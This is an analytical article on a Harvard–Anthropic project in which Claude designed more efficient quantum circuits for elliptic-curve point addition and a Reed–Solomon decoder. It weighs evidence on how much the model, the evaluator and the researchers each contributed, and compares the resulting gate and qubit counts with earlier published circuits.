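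Hill climbing doesn't require every change to produce an equivalent circuit. *Exploring ab initio machine synthesis of quantum circuits* (2022) describes a version that tries every single change to the current circuit, keeps the best result and repeats. This version quickly gets stuck at a local minimum, a design that no single change improves, even though better designs are more than one change away.

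The small circuit from the first section, which has three Toffoli gates, shows how this happens. Replacing the last Toffoli gate with a measurement and a controlled-Z correction would save a Toffoli gate. Both changes have to be made together, because the measurement alone fails the phase test and the correction alone has no measurement result to act on. A hill climber that accepts only correct circuits and makes one change at a time would therefore stay at three Toffoli gates, while a language model that knows the technique can make both changes at once.

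### What feedback adds

Macarone-Palmieri and Lo Franco (2026), in *Quantum Circuit Generation via test-time learning with large language models*, tested a simple loop on a different task. GPT-5.2, an older model than Mythos 5, received a circuit of 35 gates on 25 qubits and had to rearrange it to produce as much entanglement as possible without adding or removing gates. The measure of entanglement, for N qubits, is

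Q = (2/N) Σ (1 − Tr ρᵢ²)

where Tr ρᵢ² is 1 if qubit i has a state of its own and ½ if it is fully entangled with the others. Q therefore runs from 0 to 1, and here higher is better. The paper prints a 4 in place of the 2, which would make the maximum 2, but its results fit the formula above. One of its circuits leaves 5 of the 25 qubits unentangled and fully entangles the rest, and it scores 0.80.

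The number of attempts matters because these circuits create superpositions, and the evaluator has to simulate about 34 million amplitudes for each one. Each run allowed 45 evaluations, in three batches of 15. After each evaluation, the model received a one-sentence report of how much its last change had raised or lowered the score. Each new batch started from the best circuit so far.

Two of the 11 runs reached the maximum of 1, and four more reached at least 0.92. (Seven runs reached 0.92 according to the text, but the table of results lists six.) The other five ended between 0.32 and 0.77. The researchers gave random hill climbing the same 45 evaluations, and its best result in 20 runs was about 0.29.

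The comparison favours the model somewhat, because most of its runs began with better circuits. Hill climbing started from circuits that scored 0.02 or 0.08, while the model's starting circuits scored between 0.05 and 0.47. But the model's run that started at 0.05 still reached 0.77, so better starting circuits cannot explain the whole gap.

It is harder to tell how much of the success came from feedback. Macarone-Palmieri and Lo Franco reran the task with different rotation angles and removed one part of the loop at a time.

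| Version of the loop | Runs | Runs reaching 0.8 | Lowest result | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and restarts | 4 | 2 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Feedback, no restarts | 10 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Restarts, no feedback | 10 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.74 |

They conclude that feedback is the main reason the search converges. The results give some support for this, since the worst ones came from runs without feedback. But if feedback made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one between eight and five successes out of ten about a third of the time. Two runs without feedback also reached the maximum, so part of the result comes from what the model already knew about entanglement. Restarts had no measurable benefit in this sample.

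Their feedback was also much less detailed than Claude's. A sentence such as "you made it worse by 0.05" gives no reason for the change, and GPT-5.2 could not run experiments to find out why.

### Familiar designs and parallel searches

In that study, the first run from one of the starting circuits stopped at 0.32, and two further runs that began with the stuck circuit made no progress.

A related problem in Claude's searches, and the main difficulty Anthropic names, was that Claude preferred familiar approaches. This helps at first, because standard methods usually work and give the search a valid circuit to improve, but it later becomes a handicap. If every session is shown the same leading candidate and favours the same textbook method, the search keeps refining one design. The score cannot reveal this, because it ranks only the candidates Claude submits.

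Macarone-Palmieri and Lo Franco saw an extreme form of this in a small open model. Without restarts, it always produced the same circuit, a ladder of controlled-NOT gates from each qubit to the next. With feedback and a prompt asking for creativity, it found one more design, in which the first qubit connects to all the others. The larger models produced a wider range of circuits, but their prompt told them to "aim for creative leaps, not minor edits", so the study does not separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the model.

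The Harvard and Anthropic project addressed this by exploring several approaches in parallel and keeping useful candidates from each, as 林 describes. This gives a new approach time to improve before it has to compete with a well-developed one. The researchers also occasionally asked Claude to think more broadly.

The AlphaEvolve project on molecular geometry ran several independent searches in parallel and periodically gave all of them the best solution found so far. This sharing spreads a good idea quickly, but if it happens too often, every search ends up working on the same design. In Google DeepMind's later project, teams of agents share a wiki with the best verified solution, reusable proofs and notes on dead ends, and they criticize each other's proposals at scheduled conferences. In that project's fusion search, Kohli notes, a design found at the 49th iteration sharply reduced the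 resources the circuit needed, but the final circuit does not use it.

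## Two searches step by step: elliptic-curve addition and an error-correcting decoder

In two of the eight tasks, Claude changed both the algorithm and the gates that carry it out. For elliptic-curve point addition, it adapted a method that ordinary cryptographic software uses but that had been impractical in quantum circuits. For the Reed–Solomon decoder, it replaced one textbook algorithm with another and then measured how much memory the new one needs.

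### Why inversion dominates point addition

The formula for the slope, λ = (y − b) / (x − a), contains the only division in the definition of a point addition. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) lists the operations that follow it as multiplication, squaring, addition and subtraction. To divide by x − a, a circuit finds its inverse and multiplies by that. Modulo 7, anyone can find an inverse by trying all six possibilities, but a 256-bit prime leaves far too many to try, so the circuit has to calculate the inverse. Antipov reports that this step takes most of the resources in a point addition.

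An inversion takes more work than a multiplication. A circuit can multiply two 256-bit numbers with 256 conditional additions, one for each bit of the multiplier. An inversion takes several hundred steps, each with additions on more than one pair of numbers. The circuit then has to clear the temporary values the inversion leaves behind, which roughly doubles the work. Litinski's circuit, the one Papa checked, also needs a second division to clear λ.

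Shor's algorithm repeats all of this for each fixed point it adds. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* formalizes a version that adds one fixed point for each bit of a multiplier, so with a 256-bit multiplier, removing one gate from the addition removes 256 from the whole run. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, calls Shor's algorithm the main threat that quantum computers pose to cryptography. Other groups had already published improved circuits for point addition that year.

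### The divstep rule

Daniel Bernstein and Bo-Yin Yang introduced the divstep method in their 2019 paper *Fast constant-time gcd computation and modular inversion*. They wanted a calculation whose running time does not depend on its inputs, because an attacker who can time a program may learn about its secrets. The documentation of libsecp256k1, a cryptography library written for Bitcoin, explains the method with short Python programs.

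The method keeps three whole numbers: a small counter δ, an odd number f, and a number g. To invert x modulo a prime p, it starts from (1, p, x) and applies one of three rules at each step.

- Halve, if g is even: (δ, f, g) → (δ + 1, f, g/2)
- Add, if g is odd and δ is 0 or less: (δ, f, g) → (δ + 1, f, (g + f)/2)
- Swap, if g is odd and δ is more than 0: (δ, f, g) → (1 − δ, g, (g − f)/2)

Since f is always odd, g + f and g − f are even whenever g is odd, so dividing by 2 never leaves a fraction. After enough steps, g reaches 0 and f is 1 or −1. Any further steps only raise δ, so a program can run the same number of steps for every input.

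The inverse comes from two more numbers, d and e, which start at 0 and 1. They go through the same additions, subtractions, swaps and halvings as f and g, but modulo p. Throughout, x × d equals f and x × e equals g, modulo p. Here is the full run for x = 3 and p = 7. Halving modulo 7 means multiplying by 4, because 2 × 4 leaves remainder 1.

| Step | Rule | (δ, f, g) afterwards | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
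| Start | | (1, 7, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Swap | (0, 3, −2) | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | Halve | (1, 3, −1) | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Swap | (0, −1, −2) | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | Halve | (1, −1, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Swap | (0, −1, 0) | 2 | 0 |

At the end, f is −1 and d is 2, which agrees with 3 × 2 = 6 ≡ −1 (mod 7). Negating d gives −2 ≡ 5 (mod 7), the inverse of 3.

The way the method chooses a rule would suit a quantum circuit well, because the choice depends only on the last bit of g and the sign of a small counter. Older binary versions of Euclid's algorithm compare two full-length numbers at each step, and comparing two 256-bit numbers takes about as many Toffoli gates as adding them.

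It does need more steps. Bernstein and Yang's original bound for 256-bit numbers is 741 steps. A later version of the method starts the counter at ½ instead of 1 and needs about a fifth fewer. The Harvard and Anthropic group gives a worst case of 590, which is consistent with that reduction.

### What each step forgets

The method is easy to run forwards, but a quantum circuit must also be able to run it backwards. Suppose only the state (0, 3, −2) remains after step 1. In this run it came from (1, 7, 3) by a swap, but halving (−1, 3, −4) or applying the add rule to (−1, 3, −7) would give the same state. Every step in the run has this ambiguity.

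| Step | State afterwards | Actual previous state | Other states that lead to the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 3, −2) | (1, 7, 3) | (−1, 3, −4) and (−1, 3, −7) |
| 2 | (1, 3, −1) | (0, 3, −2) | (0, 3, −5) |
| 3 | (0, −1, −2) | (1, 3, −1) | (−1, −1, −4) and (−1, −1, −3) |
| 4 | (1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −2) | (0, −1, −1) |
| 5 | (0, −1, 0) | (1, −1, −1) | (−1, −1, 0) and (−1, −1, 1) |

The counter δ can narrow down which step came last. A swap always leaves δ at 0 or below, and the add rule always leaves it at 1 or below. If δ is 2 or more, the last step must have been a halving. If δ is 1, it was either a halving or an add, and if δ is 0 or less, it could have been any of the three.

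The obvious fix is to record one bit per step, 1 if g was odd and 0 if it was even. The run above produces the record 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Because δ starts at 1 and its later values depend only on these bits, the record is also enough to distinguish an add from a swap. The circuit runs backwards by reading the record from the end.

On a laptop, a 590-bit record would fill 74 bytes, which the program could soon overwrite. In a quantum circuit, the record takes 590 qubits, which can't be reused until the circuit has undone the steps. Even for the shorter 533-step version, an uncompressed record held alongside two 256-bit numbers would need 533 + 512 = 1,045 qubits. One of the group's published point-addition circuits uses at most 935 qubits in total. Gu and colleagues describe divsteps as "previously impractical for reversible integer arithmetic".

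### Working out the past from the numbers that remain

Claude's alternative was to recover past branches from the numbers the circuit still holds. The companion numbers make this possible. Since x × d equals f modulo p at every step, x is always f divided by d modulo p. After step 3, for example, f is −1 and d is 2. Dividing by 2 modulo 7 means multiplying by 4, so x is −4, which equals 3 modulo 7. Rerunning the method from x shows which rule it applied at each step, so the current values determine the whole history.

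But rerunning the method is impractical because it involves another full inversion, and computing f/d is itself a division. A useful rule has to identify a past branch with few gates and work at hundreds of points in the calculation.

Circuit designers already had a rule of this type for a different inversion method. The circuit in *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* has two selector bits for each step. It keeps one and erases the other by checking whether one of two running numbers, r and s, is even. This works because each step doubles one of the numbers, making it even, while the other is odd. The check needs only one bit, but the circuit still has to store the selector it keeps for every step.

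For divsteps, Claude's first recovery rules worked only on small examples, Antipov reports. An invented rule shows how easily that can happen. In the run for x = 3, every swap leaves δ at 0 and every other step leaves it at 1, which suggests that a δ of 0 or less always means a swap. The rule also holds throughout the run for x = 1. But the run for x = 2 goes

(1, 7, 2) → (2, 7, 1) → (−1, 1, −3) → (0, 1, −1)

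and its third step is an add that leaves δ at 0. A few successful cases would have been poor evidence for the rule, and for 256-bit numbers no number of successful cases could cover more than a tiny fraction of the inputs.

After those failures, Claude turned from examples to algebra. It derived new relations between the numbers in the calculation and used them to find a formula for recovering past steps. It tested the formula numerically, then wrote a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every line of a proof. Testing first makes sense because numerical tests are quick and can expose a mistake in the algebra before work on a formal proof begins. The whole search took about 53 hours.

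Recovering a branch with the formula takes gates, so the circuit does this only for some branches. According to 林, who draws on the project's public files, it recovers the branches that need few gates to recover and records the ones that need many. Designs that record more branches use fewer gates but more qubits.

The score formula gives a rough limit on how many gates the circuit should use to recover a branch. In the 935-qubit circuit, lowering the peak by one qubit improves the score about as much as removing 4,300 gates. If recovering one branch removes one qubit, and the circuit has to do it once in each of two divisions, each recovery must take fewer than about 2,150 gates to improve the score. That is roughly eight additions of 256-bit numbers. The real calculation is more complicated because not every recovered branch lowers the peak.

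### What the Lean proof covers

The proof covers the mathematics of branch recovery and shows that 590 steps are enough in the worst case. 林 notes that the project's documentation says the proof does not cover the complete quantum circuit or its resource counts. The evidence for several other facts about the circuit therefore comes from the evaluator.

| What has to be true | Support |
|---|---|
| The recovery formula identifies the right branch | Lean proof |
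| 590 steps are enough for every input | Lean proof |
| 533 steps are enough for nearly every input | Random tests, with at most 20 failures in 100,000 |
| The gates carry out the formulas and leave work qubits clean | The same random tests |
| The circuit uses 4,006,673 Toffoli gates and 935 qubits | The evaluator's count |

If a programmer had copied the formula into gates incorrectly, the proof would still be valid and only the tests could reveal the mistake.

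The gap between 590 and 533 steps is easier to understand with a small example. Modulo 7, g reaches 0 after four steps when x is 2, after five when x is 1, 3 or 4, and after six when x is 5 or 6. A six-step circuit handles every input. A five-step circuit leaves g at −1 for two of the six inputs, which is too many failures to be worth saving one step. With 256-bit numbers, so few inputs need the last 57 steps that leaving them out fits within the failure budget.

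If the circuit's four million gates were spread evenly over its 533 steps, each step would use about 7,500 gates, and restoring the 57 omitted steps would add about 430,000, or 11%. Going back to 590 steps would remove this source of failure, which could be worthwhile for an application that might use unusual inputs. The proof guarantees that no more than 590 steps would be needed.

A proof that does not cover the individual gates is not unusual. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* proves that the coordinate formulas for point addition are right as long as no denominator is zero. But its point-addition circuit depends on verified circuits for division and the coordinate updates, which the paper assumes already exist. Connecting a concrete circuit for P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, to the algorithm's final measurements also remains to be done.

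### A decoder with a fixed number of steps

The second case is a decoder for DQI, the algorithm that turns an optimization problem into a decoding problem. DQI prepares a superposition of many error patterns and calculates the syndrome of each one. It then has to erase the patterns and keep only the syndromes, because leftover patterns would spoil the interference that makes good solutions more likely. To erase a pattern, the circuit must work it out from its syndrome, which is what the decoder does.

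According to Antipov, the previous circuit used the extended Euclidean algorithm, which here works on polynomials built from the syndrome. It divides one polynomial by another, then divides the divisor by the remainder, and repeats this until the remainder's degree is low enough. Claude instead chose the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, which treats the syndrome as a sequence of numbers and finds the shortest rule that predicts each number from the ones before it. That rule gives the positions of the errors.

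In a small Reed–Solomon code modulo 7 that can correct two errors, errors of size 1 at the positions labelled 2 and 3 produce the syndrome 5, 6, 0, 6. Each number is 2ᵏ + 3ᵏ modulo 7, for k from 1 to 4. Berlekamp–Massey reads the numbers one at a time.

| Number read | Prediction | Rule after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 × the last number |
| 6 | 4 | 4 × the last number |
| 0 | 3 | 4 × the last number + 5 × the one before |
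| 6 | 2 | 5 × the last number + the one before |

Every prediction was wrong, and after each one the algorithm adjusted its rule to fit all the numbers read so far. The final rule corresponds to the polynomial 1 − 5z − z². Modulo 7, this factors into (1 − 2z)(1 − 3z), and the 2 and the 3 are the positions of the errors.

Now suppose there is only one error, of size 1 at position 3. The syndrome is 3, 2, 6, 4. Berlekamp–Massey finds the rule "3 × the last number" at its first step, and the other three steps confirm it. Berlekamp–Massey always takes four steps for a syndrome of four numbers, while the extended Euclidean algorithm needs two polynomial divisions for the first syndrome and only one for the second.

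That flexibility doesn't help a quantum circuit, which needs the gates for the longest case anyway. The circuit also has to allow for divisions of different lengths, since the lengths of the polynomials depend on the data. With Berlekamp–Massey, the circuit can repeat one block of gates a fixed number of times. The block still contains decisions, such as whether to make the rule longer, but they always come at the same place in the block.

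The Toffoli count fell from 5.1 million to 440,000, a factor of nearly 12. According to Antipov, this reduction was in the most resource-intensive part of the decoder, and Claude made further changes after choosing the new algorithm, so the new algorithm accounts for an unknown share of the reduction.

### Nineteen qubits instead of hundreds

Berlekamp–Massey still needs memory. For a few inputs, the calculation produces exceptional intermediate values that the circuit must store to clean up properly. One plausible source is a prediction that is right by accident. In the two-error example, the rule becomes longer at every other step, and an accidental success can break that pattern. A circuit designed for the worst case would reserve hundreds of qubits for many such values.

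Claude ran 403 million simulations to measure how often exceptional values occur, and found that space for one is almost always enough. The circuit reserves 19 qubits for it. About one run in 10,000 needs more space and gives a wrong result, which the specification permits.

A simple model helps explain why one value is a sensible number. If exceptions occur independently, and two or more occur in one run out of 10,000, the standard formula for rare independent events (the Poisson distribution) gives these rates.

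| Exceptional values the circuit can store | Share of runs that fail | Expected failures in 403 million simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 5.7 million |
| 1 | 0.01% | 40,300 |
| 2 | 0.00005% | 190 |

Only the middle failure rate comes from the reported results, and real exceptions may not be independent. If they are independent, the first 19 qubits reduce the failure rate by a factor of about 140. Space for a second value would probably take another 19 qubits and would prevent failures that the specification already accepts.

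A simulation of this size can measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 precisely. It would produce about 40,000 failures, so random variation would change the estimate by only about half a percent. A test of 100,000 samples would produce about ten failures, and the estimate could easily be off by a third. Claude could run so many simulations because it only needed to track the algorithm's memory use, which an ordinary program can do without simulating a circuit gate by gate.

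Whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is low enough depends on how the larger algorithm uses the circuit. If DQI uses the decoder once per run, failures can change the probability of any result by at most 2 percentage points, by the 2√ε limit from the earlier section. A circuit that repeats a risky operation thousands of times needs a much lower failure rate for that operation.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced that problem a month later in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*. They used a language model to redesign a circuit for factoring 2048-bit numbers, and adopted Gu and colleagues' file format for circuits. Their circuit performs arithmetic with about 20,000 small primes, one after another. Like Claude, they saved qubits by reserving less space than the worst case requires. They cut one set of registers from about 32 bits to 26 or 27, so occasionally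 a sum does not fit and the result is wrong.

These overflows have a probability of around 1 in 10 billion, so 403 million simulations would be expected to produce about 0.04 of them. There would almost certainly be none, so the simulations couldn't distinguish an acceptable design from one that fails ten times as often. Li and colleagues therefore calculate upper limits mathematically. For the 26-bit registers, a computer goes through every entry in the relevant tables for each prime and calculates how likely the sums are to stray too far from their average. The resulting limit on 2√ε is 0.0000337, which corresponds to a failure rate of roughly 3 in 10 billion. To support that limit with 95% confidence by sampling, they would have needed about 10 billion simulations without a failure.

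### What the evaluator contributed

In the point-addition search, the evaluator could reject a circuit that recovered the wrong branch, because that mistake leaves work qubits dirty or corrupts the answer. It also counted the gates and qubits used to recover each branch. But it could not guide Claude to the formula through small improvements, because a circuit whose rule works on half of all inputs fails the test and gets no score, just like one whose rule never works. Claude derived the formula using algebra, and the proof showed that it also holds for untested numbers.

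The evaluator played a larger part in the decoder result. Its failure budget allowed the 19-qubit design, and its score rewarded the saving. It also checked the finished circuit, which the 403 million simulations had not. Claude chose the algorithm and had the idea of measuring how much memory the calculation uses. Elwyn Berlekamp and James Massey had published the algorithm in the late 1960s, so Claude's work here was mainly recognizing that it suits a quantum circuit and adapting it to one. Divsteps were also already known, but the formula for recovering their branches was new mathematics.

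## What people did, what Claude did, and how long it took

People picked the problems, described them and decided what would count as a better circuit. Claude then worked out the branch-recovery formula and chose the new decoding algorithm. The table shows the project's steps in order.

| Stage | Who did it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the eight tasks | The researchers | Anthropic says the team gave Claude the eight specifications |
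| Writing the specifications | The researchers | The same statement |
| Building the evaluator | The researchers | Anthropic says Claude received it along with the specifications |
| Choosing the score and failure budgets | The researchers | Both belong to the evaluator; 林 found the limit of 20 failures in the public test program |
| Configuring the search | The researchers | Antipov reports that they set the starting conditions |
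| Proposing designs | Claude | Gu and colleagues |
| Testing designs | The evaluator, plus Claude's own experiments | Gu and colleagues for the evaluator, Antipov for the experiments |
| Proving properties | Claude wrote the proof and Lean checked it | Antipov |
| Selecting results | The search software between rounds, the researchers for publication | An inference from how the search works and from the list of authors |
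| Writing the paper | The four researchers | The list of authors |

Some of this evidence is weak. The researchers supplied the evaluator, but they may have used Claude to help write its code. A paper's author list shows who takes responsibility for the paper, but it doesn't show who drafted each sentence.

The early choices had a large effect on the results. The 533-step inversion and the decoder's 19-qubit memory both depend on failure budgets that people set, and a specification that allowed no failures would have ruled out both. The researchers also chose routines that an evaluator can test one input at a time, so every problem Claude worked on had a fast and reliable check.

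The headline result of seven out of eight is the group's success rate only if it reported every task it tried. Neither Antipov nor 林 mentions whether there were others.

### "Working largely on its own"

Anthropic uses this phrase right after explaining that the team gave Claude the specifications and the evaluator, so it describes the search, not the whole project, and it seems fair as a description of the search. Antipov says nobody intervened during ordinary rounds, though the researchers sometimes asked for a wider search. 林 reports that in the elliptic-curve run, people gave Claude only the initial brief and occasional requests to explore more broadly.

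Both journalists relied on the company's own account, so their reports don't independently confirm it. 林's description also covers only one of the eight tasks.

In their abstract, Gu and colleagues use the more modest term "evaluator-guided LLM co-design" and present the search framework as their own contribution. Antipov goes further than Anthropic and concludes that the model can check its own solutions. Claude did check its ideas with simulations and the Lean proof, but the researchers supplied the test that determined whether a circuit counted as correct.

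The company had used almost the same wording a month earlier. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, "working largely autonomously", wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. A person set the goal for that project too. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on it. But Peng didn't have to build an evaluator, because Lean could already check proofs. Andrew Wiles had also published the first proof of the theorem in 1995. The circuit project needed more preparation from people before Claude could start.

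### What a prompt to think more broadly can contribute

If the prompts were really as general as a request to think more broadly, the ideas were Claude's. Such a request contains no technical information, so neither divsteps nor the recovery formula could have come from it.

Such a prompt could still determine whether a search succeeds, because Claude tended to stick with familiar methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude has a 5% chance of abandoning a familiar approach in any round, and that a prompt raises this to 50% for one round. Over ten rounds, the chance that Claude tries something else at least once is about 40% with no prompts, 68% with one, and 91% with three.

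When a researcher steps in could also matter. A researcher who does so when the score has stopped improving has judged that a better design probably exists and that the current approach won't lead to it, which Claude would otherwise have to judge itself.

The exact wording matters even more. "Try something quite different" contains no hint about the solution, but "do you really need to store every branch?" would nearly reveal the central idea of the elliptic-curve circuit. In the AlphaEvolve experiments on molecular geometry, specific advice in the prompts accounted for most of the improvement. The initial brief could also contain such hints.

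Outsiders could answer part of the question from a complete log, which would need to include the time and wording of every human message and the candidates before and after it. With the public code that 林 describes, they can check the circuits and look for hints in the specifications, but they can't reconstruct the conversation that produced a design.

Even a perfect log of one run can't show what would have happened without the prompts. For that, the group would have to repeat the search many times under different conditions:

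- no prompts after the initial brief
- the same general prompt at fixed intervals, sent by a timer
- prompts from a researcher who is watching the results

If the runs prompted by the timer did as well as those prompted by the researcher, human judgement during the run would have added little. The prompts would have been unnecessary if the runs without them also did as well.

The number of repeats needed depends on the size of the effect. If prompts raised the success rate from 20% to 90%, ten runs with prompts and ten without would be enough to show a difference. If they raised it from 50% to 80%, the group would need about 40 of each to have a good chance of detecting it. Eighty runs of 53 hours each would take 4,240 hours, or almost six months, if run one after another.

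### What the 53 hours cover

The elliptic-curve search took about 53 hours, so "under three days" is accurate for that task but not for the whole project. Antipov and 林 give no times for the other seven tasks. They also don't give costs, token counts (tokens are the small pieces of text AI companies count to measure a model's use), or any information about failed runs. It is unclear from their reports whether the 53 hours include writing the Lean proof, and whether a single run produced all the published point-addition designs.

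The 53 hours are elapsed time, not a measure of how much work was done. Claude could delegate to subagents, and the search explored several approaches in parallel, so a lot of work could fit into that time. In the Fermat project, for example, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. That averages about 14 lines per second, which suggests many sessions were working at once. Without a token count, we can't tell whether the 53 hours involved a handful of sessions or hundreds.

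The search time also excludes most of what people did:

- choosing a task and finding the best published circuit for it
- writing the specification, the reference function and the blank starting program
- building the evaluator and looking for mistakes in it
- setting up the search software and doing any trial runs
- running any earlier searches that failed
- checking the final designs, documenting the code and writing the paper

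The preparation may have taken longer than the search. To use an invented figure, if it took one person four weeks, or 160 hours, the search would make up only a quarter of the total for a single task. If the same 160 hours served all eight tasks, each task's share would be 20 hours, and the search would make up almost three quarters. In practice, only some of the preparation is shared. A simulator for quantum circuits can serve many tasks, but each task needs its own specification and reference function.

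The dates don't narrow this down much. About four months passed between the launch of Mythos 5 in June and the preprint in October, enough time for far more than one 53-hour run. The group could also have built its tools before June, using an earlier model.

Rerunning the tests is much easier than rerunning the search. 林 suggests that people who know some Python and quantum computing can start with a single task on an ordinary computer. Repeating the full search would also require paying for model calls and computing resources. Outsiders can therefore verify the circuits fairly easily, but they have to rely on the company for the 53-hour figure.

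### FeMoco and an earlier human result

FeMoco is a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulfur atoms in an enzyme that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Chemists want to simulate it, and researchers often use it to estimate what a quantum computer would need for a useful calculation. Over eight years, many groups reduced the estimate from about 50 trillion Toffoli gates to 340 million, which is a nearly 150,000-fold reduction, or about 4.4-fold per year on average.

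At that pace, a twelvefold reduction like the one in Claude's decoder would take about 20 months. The 53 hours were for the elliptic-curve task, and the decoder may have taken more or less time, which is one reason it would be wrong to conclude that Claude did 20 months of work in 53 hours.

The two periods also measure different things. Eight years is the time between publications, which includes teaching, other projects, writing and waiting for reviewers. The groups had to invent new methods, and each could build on the others' published work. Claude started with decades of published work on algorithms and circuits, including the divstep method. The FeMoco estimates are for a complete simulation, while each of Claude's tasks was a single routine. A large saving in one routine may have little effect on a whole application if most of the gates are elsewhere.

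A closer human comparison is quantum computing researcher Craig Gidney's work on the same operation. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) describes finding a better way to do elliptic-curve point addition about a year earlier, which cut the resources needed for quantum attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography by a factor of ten. Gidney doesn't say how many hours the idea took.

The post does show why publication dates are a poor guide to how long the research took. Gidney moves between projects and can take months to write up a result. This time, some people also pushed back because they doubted that publishing it was wise. Measuring from one paper to the next would count all of that time as research.

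### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, found a better attack on HAWK when it was one of nine candidates left in a selection process at NIST, the US standards agency. According to *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, HAWK's keys would now have to be twice as large to provide the same security, which removes many of its advantages. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

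The two projects took similar amounts of time, but the tasks were different. A cryptanalyst looks for a weakness that may not exist, and may have little to measure until an idea works. In the circuit search, every correct design received a score, so Claude could tell whether it was making progress. For HAWK, Anthropic used a setup similar to Claude Code, its programming tool, while the circuit project used evolutionary search with a separate evaluator.

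The HAWK figure is still useful because it comes with a price, which works out to about $1,700 an hour. That would pay 17 people $100 an hour each, which is another reason not to read 60 hours of elapsed time as 60 hours of one expert's work. At the same rate, the elliptic-curve search would have cost about $88,000. This is a rough guess, because the two projects may have had very different numbers of sessions and different prices per token. If it is close, the 80 repeat runs for measuring the effect of prompts would cost around $7 million.

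## Comparing the new circuits with the best published ones

Gu and colleagues report savings in both gates and qubits for every task except elliptic-curve point addition. The circuits already published for that task differ widely in how they balance gates against qubits, so no single one is the obvious baseline.

| Task | Toffoli gates, old and new | Peak qubits, old and new | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
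| Elliptic-curve point addition | About 70 million and 4.0 million, against Luo and colleagues | 838 and 935 | No single baseline |
| Reed–Solomon decoder | 5.1 million and 440,000 in its largest part | Lower | Nearly 12-fold in gates, for that part |
| Hermitian-code decoder | Lower | Lower | Both counts |
| Gaussian function | Lower | Lower | 39-fold |
| Rotation step of the HHL algorithm | Lower | Lower | 32-fold |
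| The other three tasks | Lower | Lower | Both counts |

The Gaussian function is the bell curve of statistics. HHL, named after Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, is a quantum algorithm for solving systems of linear equations. One of its steps rotates a qubit by an angle that a circuit has to compute from a number in a register.

These gains are hard to compare with each other. The decoder's factor of 12, for example, applies only to the gates in one part of the circuit. If that part had used 80% of the decoder's gates (an invented figure), the whole decoder's gate count would have fallen by a factor of about 3.7, because the other 20% would not have changed.

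### Point addition against the earlier circuits

The most compact earlier circuit, designed by Luo and colleagues, uses 838 qubits and about 70 million Toffoli gates. Claude's design uses 935 qubits and 4,006,673 Toffoli gates, which is 12% more qubits but 17 times fewer gates. Antipov reports the comparison in those terms, but the article's headline is less careful. It gives a 17-fold cut in the cost of breaking cryptography, which is true only in comparison with Luo's circuit.

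Two other groups had made different choices earlier in 2026, each designing one version that uses fewer qubits and one that uses fewer gates. In March, Babbush and colleagues at Google announced two circuits for secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin uses. They kept the designs secret because they worried about attacks, and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a claim is true without revealing the evidence. Schrottenloher then published designs with similar qubit and gate counts and released the code.

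| Circuit | Toffoli gates | Peak qubits | Score (gates × qubits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | About 70 million | 838 | 59 billion |
| Claude | 4.01 million | 935 | 3.75 billion |
| Babbush, fewer qubits | 2.69 million | 1,175 | 3.16 billion |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 2.39 million | 1,192 | 2.85 billion |
| Babbush, fewer gates | 2.10 million | 1,425 | 2.99 billion |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1.86 million | 1,446 | 2.70 billion |

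Lower scores are better. Luo's design scores almost 16 times as high as Claude's, but the other four score lower than Claude's. Schrottenloher's gate-saving circuit has 55% more qubits than Claude's but less than half as many gates. Claude's circuit would need about 28% fewer gates to match its score with 935 qubits. But the 935-qubit design is only one of several variants, and others may score better.

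Claude's design extends the trade-off curve. Each circuit in the table uses more qubits and fewer gates than the one above it, so none beats another on both counts. If a future machine had 1,000 logical qubits to spare for this operation, Luo's would be the only earlier circuit in the table that fit, and it would need 70 million gates. Claude's would also fit and would need four million. On a machine with 1,500 logical qubits, Schrottenloher's would be the better choice.

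The difference in qubits comes largely from the record of past steps. Schrottenloher's circuits use a binary version of Euclid's algorithm and store every choice it makes, which takes about 2.12 qubits per bit of the prime, or 543 for a 256-bit prime. Storing two 256-bit numbers as well brings the total to 1,055, before any other workspace. Claude's circuit has only 423 qubits left after storing two such numbers, too few to hold a record of that size.

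### Special primes

Schrottenloher's better score also depends on the curve. The prime for secp256k1 is 2²⁵⁶ − 4,294,968,273, just below a power of two, so when a sum grows too large, a circuit can drop the top bit and add back a 33-bit number. This takes less work than subtracting an arbitrary 256-bit prime.

Schrottenloher also gives counts for versions of both circuits that work with any prime. The gate-saving one needs 2.81 million Toffoli gates and scores 4.06 billion, and the qubit-saving one needs 3.60 million and scores 4.29 billion. Claude's 3.75 billion would beat both. 林 describes the Harvard and Anthropic task as point addition over a 256-bit prime field, without naming a curve. If Claude's circuit gains nothing from a special prime, these general versions are the fairer comparison, and the ranking by score reverses.

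A smaller complication is that Schrottenloher's counts above leave out a step of Shor's algorithm, which has to look up each point in a table before adding it. With a table of 2¹⁶ points, the lookups add 196,608 gates and 16 qubits, which raises the score of the gate-saving circuit to about 3.01 billion. Claude's count probably leaves them out too, because a 935-qubit circuit cannot hold both points in quantum memory. Their four 256-bit coordinates would take 1,024 qubits, so one of the points must be ordinary data.

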